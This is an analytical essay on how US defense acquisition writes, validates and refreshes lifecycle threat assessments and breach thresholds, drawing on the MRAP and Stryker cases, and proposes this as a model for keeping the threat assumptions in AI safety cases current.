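# Lifecycle Threat Assessments in US Defense Acquisition as a Model for Updating the Assumptions of AI Safety Cases

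## Why a survivability claim depends on an outside threat

In US defense acquisition, a lifecycle threat assessment is an official account of what an adversary can do against a particular weapon, and what it will probably be able to do later. Intelligence analysts write the assessment and revise it for as long as the weapon is in development or service. Engineers design the weapon to counter the threats it describes, and testers use it to decide what the weapon should face in trials.

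Suppose engineers design an armored truck's hull to withstand the largest mine the enemy lays at the time, and the truck passes every test. Some years later, the enemy buries charges twice as large. The crew is no longer safe in the truck, even though its steel is as thick as before and its test records are still accurate.

Something close to this happened in Iraq to the M1114, a factory-armored version of the Humvee, the US military's light utility truck. In February 2005 the deputy commander of a Marine expeditionary force signed an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), which have a V-shaped hull. He later told auditors that the M1114 met the threat at the time, but that he made the request because he expected the enemy to find a way to defeat it. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs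 Process* (2008) found that Marine officials dropped the request that August, after the head of the Marine Corps had ordered M1114s to replace every Humvee in the theater. In October Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee hearing *The Army's M1114 Up-Armor High Mobility Multipurpose Wheeled Vehicle (UAH) Distribution Strategy* (2008), called up-armored Humvees the "gold standard" of troop protection. In the summer of 2006 insurgents responded to the better-armored Humvees by laying more mines to hit them from underneath. By May 2007 MRAPs were the Secretary of Defense's top acquisition priority, and according to the Congressional Research Service the department set out that year to replace most of the up-armored Humvees in Iraq.

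*The JLTV Applies Lessons Learned in Underbody Blast Protection* (Benesch, 2019) explains that blast pressure falls off quickly with distance, and that a Humvee's hull sits only about 14 inches above the ground, compared with two to three feet for an MRAP. A blast from below bends a flat hull until its seams fail, whereas a V-shaped hull passes more of the load to the side walls. The floor under a Humvee crew's feet is either the hull itself or attached directly to it, so the load reaches the crew through the floor and thicker doors don't reduce it.

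Mines were a known threat long before 2006. The auditors attribute 70 percent of US vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60 percent in Somalia to them, and they fault the department for going into Iraq without mine-resistant trucks that it could have bought years earlier. How much the new trucks helped is in dispute. Citing experience in the theater, the auditors report that a Marine in an MRAP was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than one in an up-armored Humvee. But Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) reports that two economists, Chris Rolfe and Ryan Sullivan, concluded from classified Pentagon data that MRAPs did not reduce deaths much more than factory-armored Humvees had. The M1114 is therefore better evidence of how fast an enemy can change its methods than of how many people died as a result.

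### The form of the argument

Survivability is a system's ability to avoid or withstand attack and still do its mission. A claim that a weapon has it comes down to an argument of this form:

1. The system has property P.
2. The adversary can do at most T.
3. Therefore the system survives.

For the conclusion to follow, P must be enough to deal with everything up to T. This can be put a little more exactly. Let R be the set of attacks that the system withstands, and let A(t) be the set of attacks that the adversary can mount at time t. The survivability claim is true at time t if every member of A(t) is also in R, or A(t) ⊆ R. R stays put unless someone modifies the system or it wears out. A(t) moves with the adversary's factories, budgets and ideas. The claim therefore has a date on it, whether or not anybody writes the date down. (Real claims are usually about probabilities of survival,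 but the dependence on A(t) is the same.)

Designers also cannot avoid the second premise by making R so large that T stops mattering. Benesch concedes that even the best vehicle on the market cannot protect its occupants against a big enough explosion. Whether a hull's limit is high enough therefore depends on which weapons the enemy has.

Testing mostly provides evidence about R. The Stryker, an armored troop carrier that the Army began to develop in fiscal 2000, went through more than 90 live-fire events on complete vehicles, according to *Stryker DVH LFT&E* (Warner, 2012), a briefing from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. Commanders in Afghanistan still judged the flat-bottomed Stryker inadequate for operations there, even after the Army had added a belly plate and energy-absorbing seats. The Army responded with a new lower hull, the "double-V", and began to deploy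 it within about 18 months. Live-fire tests and analysis confirmed that the new hull gave better protection against buried bombs, according to the same office's *Stryker DVH* (DOT&E). The original live-fire events showed how the vehicle stood up to the attacks that the testers had picked, but they could not show whether future enemies would keep to those attacks.

The second premise is an external premise, which is an assumption about the outside world in a safety or survivability argument. It can become false while the system stays the same. The Stryker program also had a case in which the first premise was false. In 2003 the Army learned that some vehicles in its first two Stryker brigades carried armor that nobody had tested or qualified, because controls between the contractor and its armor suppliers were weak. DOT&E's *Stryker Armored Vehicle* describes the remedy, a burst of tests on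 armor samples and a plan to retrofit vehicles where necessary. The Army could discover this failure by examining its own vehicles, but examining them could not have shown what insurgents in Afghanistan would bury in the road.

Many engineering arguments have external premises, such as a bridge designer's assumptions about floods. Unlike a flood, an adversary studies the design it faces. In Iraq, most attacks on vehicles had come from the side. When the Humvees got better armor, the insurgents turned to mines because of it, so the success of P was itself a reason for T to change.

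The insurgents also had mines all along, but how much they used them changed in 2006, so the assumption that failed was about the enemy's choices as well as its means. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), the instruction that governs how weapon programs use intelligence, includes both when it defines a threat as an adversary's "intention and capability" to act against US interests. Assumptions about intention are less safe to rely on, because a new missile takes years to develop and leaves traces that analysts can look for, while a decision to bury a bomb instead of placing it at the roadside can take effect within days.

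Arguments about the safety of AI systems can have the same form. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An AI developer might argue that a model's safeguards held against a team of skilled testers (P), that the people who will try to misuse the model can do no more than those testers did (T), and that the model is therefore safe to release. Here too, the second premise is about people the developer does not control, and it can become false even if the model does not change. US weapon programs have an established service for updating their version of this premise. The lessons for AI developers depend on how that service works and how closely their attackers resemble a foreign military.

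### Who supplies the premise

The program office, which manages a weapon's development, purchase and upkeep, has to make the first premise true. Its head, the program manager, answers for cost, schedule and performance to the milestone decision authority, the official who approves the program's move from one phase to the next. *Defense Intelligence* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes these roles. A more dangerous enemy makes all three harder for the manager to control, since it calls for more armor, tests and money. This is an obvious reason to have someone outside the program office describe the enemy.

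Military intelligence does that work. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the Pentagon's agency for intelligence on foreign militaries. Below it are intelligence production centers that analyze foreign weapons, such as the Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center and the Office of Naval Intelligence. The reports they produce for a weapon program include the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, the program's authoritative threat assessment.

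The separation from the program is incomplete. In the Navy, as GAO describes it, the commands that manage weapon programs hire and pay the liaison officers who request threat assessments, while the Office of Naval Intelligence produces and validates the assessments. In the Army, one command generally manages a program's threat assessments early in its life, and another typically takes over at the start of full development. Staffing also varied between the services. In July 2016 the Air Force had 243 positions for intelligence support to acquisition, the Army 73, the Navy 59 and the Marine Corps 11. The Defense Department then expected to spend $1.6 trillion on 80 major programs. The Air Force required special training for these jobs, while the Navy had no formal service-wide training. The quality of an outside threat service depends on its staff, but in 2016 the department had no common standard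 for judging whether they were ready for the work.

The remaining party is the operational testers, who give the weapon to ordinary units under conditions meant to resemble combat and judge whether those units can do their missions and survive. Each service has its own testers. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them, and the director's duties include reviewing intelligence assessments of the advancing threat and working out what they mean for tests.

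### The life of a program

A major program usually passes three formal reviews. Before Milestone A, planners compare possible solutions and choose a concept, and approval there lets the program start maturing the technology. Milestone B opens full engineering development. Milestone C opens production and deployment, which begins with low-rate production and includes operational testing. For programs that start at the beginning of this sequence, intelligence organizations are expected to provide their inputs before Milestone A, then verify or update most of them before B and again before C. The reviews follow the program's progress and do not come sooner when an adversary advances.

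After production starts, the weapon reaches initial operational capability, when it is first ready for its units to use. Most of its life is still to come. The Stryker had its Milestone B review and its main operational test in 2003. In fiscal 2020, ten of the 18 variants in DOT&E's *Stryker* entry still had flat bottoms, and DOT&E's *Stryker Family of Vehicles (FoV)* entry for fiscal 2024 covers live-fire and operational tests of a version with a new 30mm cannon. An assumption that planners made about the enemy in 2000 would have had to hold for more than two decades, or somebody would have had to notice when it stopped holding.

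### The ten-year rule

The department's general policy is Instruction 5000.86, *Acquisition Intelligence*, issued in September 2020. Programs must use relevant intelligence in every phase of the acquisition life cycle. They must also consider the emerging or future threat in their acquisition strategies, comparisons of alternatives, contracts, engineering plans and test plans, including, at a minimum, the threat expected ten years after initial operational capability. When the department asks companies for proposals, it must turn that threat into technical specifications that exceed it. In the notation above, R should cover A(t) with some margin, where t is ten years after initial operational capability.

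The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no later version of the instruction. But in January 2026 the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, replaced the process for setting military requirements that the instruction refers to throughout. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives new portfolio acquisition executives authority to move money between programs and adjust a system's features quickly, and the U.S. Air Force redesignated its acquisition executives accordingly in July 2026. If those powers work as intended, a program should be able to respond sooner when its threat assessment changes.

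The Department of Defense gives no reason for looking ten years past initial operational capability, but the timing of a program largely explains it. A weapon might need eight years, for example, to get from the choice of a concept to initial operational capability. If its designers plan for the enemy as it is when they choose the concept, their information will be eight years old before the first unit can use the weapon. If they look ten years past that point, they are planning for an enemy 18 years away. According to GAO, the department has said that adversaries develop new threats faster than it can develop systems to counter them, which makes outdated information a bigger problem.

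Upgrades also take time. A new hull has to be designed, funded, tested and produced, and the double-V Stryker took 18 months even though the program was moving quickly under intense pressure. Under the 2020 policy, the military departments are meant to compare how fast the threat is advancing with each program's schedule, so that they can plan and pay for upgrades before an adversary passes a critical intelligence parameter, a stated level of capability at which the weapon may no longer work or survive. A forecast that ended on the weapon's first day of service would not give them time to do this.

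The Stryker roughly shows what the rule can and cannot do. The Army was preparing its first Stryker brigade for Iraq in late 2003, so a ten-year forecast made then would have run to about 2013. Commanders in Afghanistan rejected the flat hull well before that. A rule like the 2020 one would have required planners to consider what explosives enemies might be burying by 2013, and the losses in Vietnam and Somalia would have given them good reason to worry. But the rule could not have ensured that they forecast correctly. The Army was still fitting new guns to Strykers in fiscal 2024, when even a correct forecast would have been out of date for about a decade.

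## How the threat baseline is written, validated and refreshed

A threat baseline is the agreed, validated description of adversary capabilities that engineers design a weapon against and testers judge it by. Until the mid-2010s, major US programs took theirs from a System Threat Assessment Report, a long document that analysts wrote separately for each weapon. It was the main threat document for milestone reviews by the Defense Acquisition Board, the panel that advises the Pentagon's top acquisition official. Complaints about these reports led to the present system of shared threat modules and VOLT reports.

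### Why the department replaced the old reports

Officials from the intelligence agencies, the services and the Pentagon's acquisition office told GAO in 2016 that the reports often ran to several hundred pages and took as long as nine months to produce. They said the reports had historically reached program offices after senior officials had approved the weapon's requirements and well after engineers had started on the design. Program managers then made little use of them beyond completing the list of documents for the next milestone meeting.

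Lateness was probably the most harmful of these faults. Suppose a report shows that an enemy missile outranges the weapon's sensors. A manager who reads this before anyone has settled the requirements can ask for better sensors, but one who reads it two years into the design has to choose between an expensive redesign and a weapon that may not survive. By then the program has a premise about the adversary on file, but its engineers have not based the design on it.

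The reports were also too general. Air Force officials working on a replacement for the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System (JSTARS), an aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, told GAO that the reports were fragmented and hard to navigate, and lacked the detail their program needed. DIA had calculated that as much as 80 percent of the reports' content was repetitive and not specific to any program.

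In a November 2013 memorandum to DIA titled *Revitalization of System Threat Assessment Reports*, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisitions asked for assessments that were more timely, relevant and dynamic. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), the memorandum relayed program officials' concern that a slow process with irregular timelines sometimes left them with outdated information. The intelligence organizations also complained that writing the same material repeatedly took up too much of their staff's time.

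DIA finished a set of pilots in 2015. One produced a VOLT report for the JSTARS replacement in three months, and another involved a Navy air and missile defense radar. The slowest of the old reports took nine months, so the JSTARS pilot shows that the new method can be quicker. But it was a single pilot that DIA ran and reported itself, and it doesn't show how quick the method is when dozens of programs want reports at once. GAO put the cost of starting to develop the new tool and its library at nearly $2.5 million over fiscal years 2015 and 2016, a tiny sum beside the price of the weapons. DIA wrote the new arrangement into its own policy in September 2016, and the department followed in August 2017.

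### How a VOLT report comes together

A program's acquisition intelligence analyst, its liaison with the intelligence organizations, starts the process by filing a formal request in an online system. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), which is optional guidance, encourages every program office to file such a request, even though the production centers cannot meet all of them. Unmet requests still give the centers evidence when they ask for more staff.

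The next step is a threat steering group, made up of program office representatives, an intelligence officer from DIA or the service's production center, testers, and the program's own analyst. Under a February 2025 Air Force instruction, Air Force programs also bring in counterintelligence agents and the weapon's future users.

The group begins with the weapon. It identifies the key performance parameters, which are the performance levels the weapon must reach to be worth buying, and the components and functions the weapon cannot do without. Then it works out which threats could affect them. (It also reviews or adds critical intelligence parameters, the levels of adversary capability that should set off a warning.)

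Suppose a surveillance aircraft has to track vehicles from 200 kilometers away and stay on station for eight hours. A jammer could blind its radar, a long-range missile could force it to fly too far away to track the vehicles, and a cyberattack on its data link could stop it from passing on what it sees. All three threats belong in the report, but a new foreign torpedo does not, because it wouldn't affect the aircraft even if it were a serious concern for the Navy.

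This order of work keeps out much of the padding that made the old reports so long, but its success depends on how well the group understands the weapon. A steering group for the Humvee would have had to notice that the floor under the crew was attached to the hull to understand how much a mine under the vehicle mattered. The Air Force instruction therefore calls for analysts to have complete access to the programs they support, including the most secret ones, if the data's owner approves.

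It also gives the program office a part in deciding which threats the report includes. The program manager has a motive to leave out threats that are expensive to counter, but nobody else knows the design as well. The testers and intelligence officers in the group are a partial safeguard because they don't have to pay for the countermeasures.

### The library of threat modules

Once the group has a list of relevant threats, the analysts look for them in the Defense Intelligence Threat Library, which DIA keeps on classified networks. The library consists of threat modules, each a reusable assessment of one topic, such as air-to-air missiles, electronic warfare or an adversary's tactics. Intelligence production centers write and revise the modules. In 2019 GAO described a collection of 300 modules, with 20-year projections of technologies and trends.

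A 20-year projection is about as long as the ten-year rule requires. A weapon with eight years of development needs an 18-year forecast. A new module covers that with two years to spare, and a two-year-old module only just covers it. A weapon with 12 years of development would need a 22-year forecast, which is longer than the projection.

The finished report covers an adversary's strategy and tactics, its present and projected forces, the performance of its weapons, trends in technology, and the spread of weapons between countries. For most programs, it maps one US weapon to every relevant threat from any country.

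Most of this material comes from the modules, but the report's writers must explain why each module matters to the particular program. The same module on air-to-air missiles could appear in reports for a fighter and for a large surveillance aircraft, but it would matter differently to each. The fighter's designers would want to know whether their aircraft can detect the missile and outmaneuver it. A large surveillance aircraft is unlikely to outmaneuver a missile, so its designers would care more about how close enemy fighters must come before they can shoot.

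Analysts save a lot of work by assessing a class of threat once and reusing the assessment across programs. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the assessment takes 30 days, explaining the threat's relevance to one program takes three days, and 20 programs face the threat. Assessing it separately for every program would take about 660 days (20 × (30 + 3)), while reusing one assessment would take about 90 (30 + (20 × 3)). Explaining relevance takes up two thirds of those 90 days, so an overstretched production center that wants to save more time will be tempted to cut it, even though it is the part that makes the report specific.

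Some intended users had feared something like this from the start. Army officials told GAO in 2016 that the new report might be less useful than the old one, because they thought it would consist of static modules without the same individual detail. Some Navy officials worried that programs would not be able to customize it. Air Force officials on the JSTARS replacement, one of the pilot programs, said DIA was introducing the tool without input from program offices. Marine Corps officials were more positive and noted that analysts could update a module faster than an old report.

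Part of this was a failure of communication. Army and Navy officials did not know that DIA meant the modules to change over time, and thought the tool was an online copy of the old report. DIA admitted that it had not "marketed" the tool effectively. GAO recommended a plan for explaining it to users and collecting their views, and the department agreed. The rules also allow some customization. A VOLT report needs to list only the modules that matter to the program, and its writers can add other information. But in 2019 GAO described greater relevance only as a potential benefit of the new reports, and the intelligence organizations were still putting the system in place. It is harder to establish whether program managers now read VOLT reports more closely than they read the old ones.

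### What validation checks

Before a program can treat its report as authoritative, someone other than its authors has to validate it. Validation of a VOLT report is a check that the report:

1. includes appropriate and complete intelligence;
2. is consistent with existing intelligence positions, the evidence and analytic standards;
3. uses accepted methods of analysis; and
4. complies with the relevant directives of the defense intelligence organizations.

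The first check guards against reports that leave out an inconvenient threat, and so against pressure from the program office to omit one. The second stops an author from inventing a view of the enemy to suit one program, and it means that two programs facing the same missile should plan around the same assessment of it. But it also means that a validated report will repeat any mistakes the intelligence organizations share. An analyst who rightly suspects that everybody has underestimated a weapon will have to get the agreed position changed before a report can reflect that suspicion.

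None of the four checks compares earlier forecasts with what adversaries went on to do. That comparison would be hard to require for a report about the 2040s, but without it, "validated" can mean only that the report is a sound account of what the intelligence organizations believe at the time. In the notation of the survivability argument, validation covers the reasoning behind an estimate of A(t), the set of attacks the adversary can mount at time t, so the estimate can pass every check and still be wrong.

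Who validates the threat baseline depends on the program's size and on who controls it. The department sorts programs into acquisition categories, and Category I holds the major ones. The Air Force instruction defines these as programs expected to cost more than $525 million in research and testing, or $3.065 billion in procurement, in fiscal 2020 dollars. The Pentagon's acquisition chief makes the milestone decisions for some of these programs, and the services make them for the rest. The rules below come from the 2021 guidebook and from AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*, a summary for acquisition staff from the same year.

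| Class of program | Who decides on milestones | Who writes the VOLT report | Who validates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major programs and large information systems under Pentagon control (categories ID and IAM) | The Pentagon's acquisition chief | An intelligence production center | DIA |
| Major programs and large information systems under a service's control (IC and IAC) | The head of the service or its acquisition executive | An intelligence production center | The service |
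| Smaller programs (II and III) | An official within the service | An intelligence production center | The service |

For everything below the first row, a single service can buy the weapon, describe the enemy and approve the description. Different offices do these jobs, and DIA is responsible for the validity of the modules they draw on. But in these cases DIA does not check the choice of modules or the account of why they matter, where a service's interest in its own program is most likely to show.

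Two directives that apply to all US intelligence agencies underlie these checks. Directive 203 sets standards of integrity and rigor for analysis, and Directive 206 sets rules for identifying sources. The Air Force tells its analysts to apply both to threat assessments, and to report biased analysis to their superiors or to an ombudsman. It also wants program offices to be able to see how analysts arrived at an assessment, and calls this "critically important when forecasting threats that do not exist yet." If no one has built a radar yet, for example, there are no recordings of its signals to compare with the forecast, so an engineer can only inspect the reasoning behind it.

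One weakness is that the analyst inside a program office, who is best placed to notice when an assessment has been distorted to suit the program, takes direction from the program manager under the same instruction. The analyst can bypass the manager by going to the ombudsman, but doing so may damage a working relationship that the rest of the system depends on.

### How one change reaches every program

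In 2019 department policy required the production centers to refresh each module at least every two years. DIA designed the modules so that analysts could also revise them between refreshes as new information came in.

If 20 aircraft programs were planning for the same foreign missile and analysts learned that its range was 150 kilometers instead of 100, someone would have had to correct 20 separate reports under the old system. A program whose report was not due for revision might have kept designing for 100 kilometers for a year or more. Under the new system, the production center responsible for the missile corrects a single module, and every VOLT report that includes the module then uses the new figure. GAO described these updates as "instantaneous and simultaneous" for the affected programs.

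Only the description of the missile changes at that speed, though. The text on relevance must also be corrected, since a paragraph explaining that an aircraft is safe at 120 kilometers will now be false. Someone in each program has to notice the change, work out how it affects the weapon, and persuade the manager to act. The new system removes the delay between the analysts' discovery and its arrival at the program office, but not the later delays. The Department of Defense's guidebook encourages programs to build machine-to-machine links that can feed threat data directly into design tools and test environments. Such a link could rerun a simulation of the aircraft against the longer-range missile overnight, but someone would still have to decide whether to pay for a new jammer.

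Sharing also spreads errors. If the analysts are wrong about the missile's range, all 20 programs are wrong in the same direction, and otherwise different aircraft can share the same vulnerability. The old reports probably offered little protection against this either, because they repeated so much of one another. But with modules, one correction fixes the error everywhere, and it makes sense to spend more effort on getting each module right because so many programs depend on it.

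The production centers found the library harder to build than they had expected. They had to agree on standard content and coordinate work across several organizations, and in 2019 some modules were still missing. The Missile Defense Agency was among the customers waiting for them, and it also wanted yearly updates. Two production centers called that unrealistic with their staff. Intelligence officials expected updates to become quicker once the first version of each module existed, which seems likely, but they did not yet know whether they could update modules every year.

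### Programs without a VOLT report

Under the 2021 guidebook, a program must have its own VOLT report if it follows the department's standard route for large weapons, called major capability acquisition, or is on DOT&E's oversight list. Other programs can share a report if their weapons perform similarly, will fight in a similar way and will enter service at about the same time.

According to AcqNotes, the milestone decision authority can waive the requirement. For a program on the DOT&E list, DOT&E must also agree. Its agreement matters because the milestone decision authority wants the program to move forward, while DOT&E has to judge whether the weapon can survive and so needs to know which threats it must survive.

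Programs on faster routes, such as those for urgent needs or quick prototypes, may benefit from a VOLT report if the intelligence organizations have time to write one, but often they don't. The program's own analyst can then write a substitute from validated reports, public sources and unfinished intelligence, though nobody validates the result. The department thinks this substitute is often better than nothing and that many managers will accept it while they wait for a formal report.

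The most developed of these substitutes is the adversary cyber threat assessment, which can be anything from a full report to a briefing or a table of threats. The analyst can strengthen it by putting specific questions to a production center. According to the guidebook, its information can satisfy the threat requirements for a program's cybersecurity strategy. The Department of Defense's policy on cybersecurity in acquisition likewise ties a program's security controls to the threats in its VOLT report "or equivalent". A program can therefore meet an official requirement with a threat description that its own staff wrote and no outside authority approved.

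This is a sensible way to handle a shortage, since a prototype with a two-year schedule cannot wait nine months for an assessment. But it removes the outside check from the programs that move fastest and have the least time to discover a mistake. The guidebook's main remedy is that analysts should share their substitutes widely and send them back to the production centers whose work they used, so that an expert on the threat has a chance to spot an error. Where the underlying intelligence does not exist, the Air Force expects its analysts to ask the intelligence agencies to collect it, and a program can record its plan for closing the gap in documents such as its acquisition strategy.

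### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 left in place

The VOLT report had little legal protection when the recent reforms began. It is a regulatory document, required by department policy rather than by Congress. The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) lets program managers propose which regulatory information they will use and in what format, subject to the milestone decision authority's approval. They cannot drop a statutory requirement unless the statute allows it. Title 10 of the US Code requires a program's acquisition strategy to take account of current intelligence assessments, so a program that got approval to drop the VOLT report would still need some up-to-date account of the threat.

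The reforms mostly changed the processes around the report. In August 2025, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out how they would wind down the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process the services had used to justify their requirements for new weapons. The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* followed in November, along with three memoranda that renamed the acquisition system, according to Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (2025). The Defense Acquisition University lists the new requirements process of January 2026 as the Joint Forces Requirement Process.

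Under the old process, DIA had a second opportunity to check the threat when a requirements document was important enough to go before the joint review bodies. DIA validated the document's threat information as part of an intelligence certification. According to AFACPO, a website on Air Force acquisition processes, the senior joint body, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, no longer validates the requirements of individual services. DIA therefore seems to have lost its regular opportunity to examine the threat behind those requirements, unless the services invite it to.

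The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* is still in force, and it lists threat modules and VOLT reports among the products that support weapon programs. The university's log shows no replacement for *Major Capability Acquisition* either. So the report, the library and the ten-year rule all remain official policy.

The Space Force (2026) provides the clearest evidence of how a service is adapting. It issued its own acquisition intelligence instruction in February 2026 and amended it in April. The instruction keeps the VOLT report as one of several kinds of tailored threat intelligence, alongside briefings and risk analyses. It requires analysts in the service's rapid acquisition office to request a tailored VOLT report from the National Space Intelligence Center for every new program, early enough to support the program's milestones. This is a stricter requirement for fast programs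 than the 2021 guidebook set.

The April amendment also fills some of the gap that the old joint process left. Every Space Force requirement now needs two intelligence certifications, whatever acquisition route it takes. The first confirms that threat intelligence informed the requirement and that the intelligence agencies can support it. The second, which comes before officials certify the acquisition strategy, confirms that the strategy uses all available threat intelligence. Sponsors are to assess the threat at the projected date of initial operational capability and throughout the requirement's expected life. If that life is 25 years, the assessment must extend 15 years beyond the department's minimum. Sponsors should also name any emerging technology that would seriously degrade the planned capability if an adversary fielded it.

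However, the Space Force's own intelligence staff issues both certifications. The service used to send its most important requirements to DIA for a check on the threat, and it now runs a more thorough procedure itself. The amendment expires in April 2027, or earlier if the Space Force rewrites the instruction.

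## Threat thresholds and what happens when an adversary crosses them

Most corrections to a threat module don't affect whether a particular weapon works. If a foreign missile turns out to fly 150 kilometers instead of 140, an aircraft that never comes closer than 300 is as safe as before. Program offices need to know which changes matter to their weapons, and the intelligence production centers, which don't have the staff to follow everything closely, need to know what to watch first.

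A critical intelligence parameter is the level of adversary capability at which a weapon may fail. A breach occurs when an adversary passes that level. The Department of Defense's 2021 guidebook compares the parameter to a key performance parameter for the enemy's weapon, and recommends it for urgent purchases, quick prototypes and software as well as for large weapons. The department's *Acquisition Intelligence* requires acquisition staff to manage all potential threats to a program but to focus on these parameters.

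### Deriving a threshold from a performance requirement

Real parameters are secret, and the guidebook refers readers to a classified network for examples. The example that follows is fictional.

Suppose a strike aircraft carries a missile with a range of 100 kilometers. One of its key performance parameters is the ability to fire at a defended target before the defenders' radar detects the aircraft. The best radar an enemy is likely to put beside such a target detects the aircraft at 80 kilometers, so the aircraft can fire undetected from 100 kilometers. The survivability claim holds as long as the radar's detection range stays below 100 kilometers, so the critical intelligence parameter is a radar that can detect the aircraft at that distance.

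US analysts are unlikely to see an adversary test its radar against an aircraft like this one, so they need to restate the parameter in terms of things they can measure. A radar pulse spreads out as it travels, and its strength falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, so the radar receives a signal that falls with the fourth power of the distance. A larger antenna collects more of the echo. It also narrows the beam, but a radar with a narrower beam has to point it in more directions to search the same sky and can spend less time on each, which cancels the benefit. For a radar that must search a fixed region in a fixed time, this gives

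D = k × (W × S)^(1/4)

where D is the detection range, W is the radar's average power, S is the area of its antenna, and k covers everything else, including how strongly the aircraft reflects radar waves.

To increase a radar's range from 80 kilometers to 100, a factor of 1.25, its power times antenna area must grow by a factor of 1.25⁴, or 2.44. Analysts can estimate antenna area from photographs and power from intercepted signals, so they can watch for a radar whose power times area reaches 2.44 times the present figure. Range grows with the fourth root of power, which helps the aircraft, since an enemy that doubles its radar's power gains only 19 percent in range.

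The Department of the Air Force's February 2025 instruction asks for parameters that name the foreign capabilities of greatest concern by type, number, mix of forces and technical characteristics, such as the thickness of armor or the noise a vessel makes. Numbers can matter as much as quality. If a ship runs out of interceptors after 30 incoming missiles, the right parameter may be an enemy's ability to fire 31 at once, however old the missiles are.

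Official definitions leave some doubt about where to set the threshold. In the Air Force instruction, the parameter marks the point at which a foreign system "may compromise" the mission. According to *Acquisition Intelligence*, an adversary that defeats the parameter "will impede" the weapon's survivability and its other qualities. A threshold of 100 kilometers fits the stronger wording, because the claim about the aircraft is false once a radar reaches that range. A threshold of 90 kilometers would give some warning, but it would also produce breaches while the aircraft could still do its job. Officials who receive many such breaches may stop taking them seriously.

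### Who sets the threshold and who watches it

In the Air Force, intelligence analysts in the commands that will use the weapon, or the program's sponsors, draw up the parameters soon after the key performance parameters are final. They consult the service's intelligence centers and, if necessary, other agencies. The program's own analysts help identify parameters and submit them through the online system they use to request a VOLT report. Each parameter then appears on the program's page in the threat library.

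The National Air and Space Intelligence Center and the National Space Intelligence Center watch for breaches. This division of labor makes sense because the users and engineers know what would defeat the weapon, while the centers know what adversaries are building. It also keeps the people who would have to pay for a response from deciding whether a breach has occurred.

The commands that buy and maintain weapons do have influence over the thresholds themselves, because they can "mature" a parameter or retire it as the program develops and the threat changes. For instance, early in the invented program, the aircraft's radar reflection would be an estimate. Once engineers had measured a prototype, they could replace the rough figure of 2.44 with a better one. If the aircraft later got a missile with a range of 200 kilometers, the old parameter would be useless, so the command would retire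 it and set another. But a command could also retire a parameter because an adversary was about to pass it. The Air Force instruction does not expressly require the intelligence centers to agree to a retirement, which looks like a gap in an otherwise careful separation of roles.

Some threats endanger weapons in several services at once. A better air defense radar could affect Air Force bombers, Navy fighters and Army helicopters, each with its own program office and parameters. The Pentagon's acquisition chief is therefore supposed to set parameters for portfolios of weapons across the services and submit them to the intelligence organizations for monitoring.

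### Monitoring, review, forecast and notice

The Air Force instruction gives the two centers four duties. They must have procedures to:

1. monitor the parameters continuously, which the instruction calls "resource dependent";
2. review and update them comprehensively from time to time;
3. forecast breaches "as able", so that programs can adjust before an adversary passes a threshold; and
4. notify programs of breaches that have occurred.

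The qualifications apply to continuous monitoring and forecasting, the two duties that can give a program early warning. The Air Force has good reason to qualify these duties, because production centers are short of staff and nobody can promise to forecast what a foreign government will build. But the aim in the same instruction is for programs to adjust before any parameter is breached, and they can hardly do that without forecasts.

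A forecast has to come early enough to leave time for a response, as the invented aircraft shows. Suppose analysts expect the product of the enemy radar's power and antenna area to grow by 12 percent a year. It would then reach 2.44 times its present level in ln 2.44 / ln 1.12 years, or about 7.9 years. If a retrofit takes six years from the decision to the last modified aircraft, the decision must be made within 1.9 years.

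At that deadline, the radar will detect the aircraft at only about 84 kilometers, which leaves a margin of nearly 16 kilometers. A program manager who looks only at present performance will see no urgent reason to spend money. But if the manager waits for the breach, the retrofit will not be finished until six years later, when the radar's range will have grown to about 119 kilometers. A retrofit designed to beat a 100-kilometer radar will then be obsolete when it arrives.

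The deadline also depends heavily on figures that analysts know only roughly. The table below shows the time left to decide on the six-year retrofit at various growth rates, first if the radar detects the aircraft at 80 kilometers today, and then if the true range is 85.

| Yearly growth in power times antenna area | Time left if the range is now 80 km | Time left if the range is now 85 km |
|---|---|---|
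| 8 percent | 5.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 12 percent | 1.9 years | 0.3 years too late |
| 16 percent | None | 1.6 years too late |
| 20 percent | 1.1 years too late | 2.4 years too late |

At 12 percent growth, an error of five kilometers in the starting range is enough to make the decision late. The fourth root that slows the enemy's gains in range also causes this sensitivity, because a radar with 6 percent more range than analysts thought has 27 percent more power times antenna area. A forecast would therefore mislead the program manager if it gave only the figure of 7.9 years and not how early the breach could plausibly come.

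Periodic reviews are a poor substitute for monitoring in a case like this. The Air Force instruction sets no interval for them, and if a center reviewed the parameter only every two years, the whole 1.9-year window could fall between two reviews.

The military departments have to compare the two timelines under *Acquisition Intelligence*, and they need figures from three groups to do it. The intelligence center can estimate the 7.9 years, the engineers know how long a retrofit takes, and the budget staff know when money could be available. The Air Force instruction helps somewhat by letting the program's analysts draw on financial specialists, who can estimate what a change would cost. In the Space Force's rapid acquisition office, analysts are expected to track the progress of threats themselves and go to the program manager when something changes, which brings the two timelines together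 in one place.

The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests that digital links between threat data and program offices could improve the reporting of breaches, and that artificial intelligence could eventually replace some of the labor. A program could then recalculate its table whenever a center revised the radar module. The growth rate would still be the hardest figure to supply, since it depends on what the adversary decides to build.

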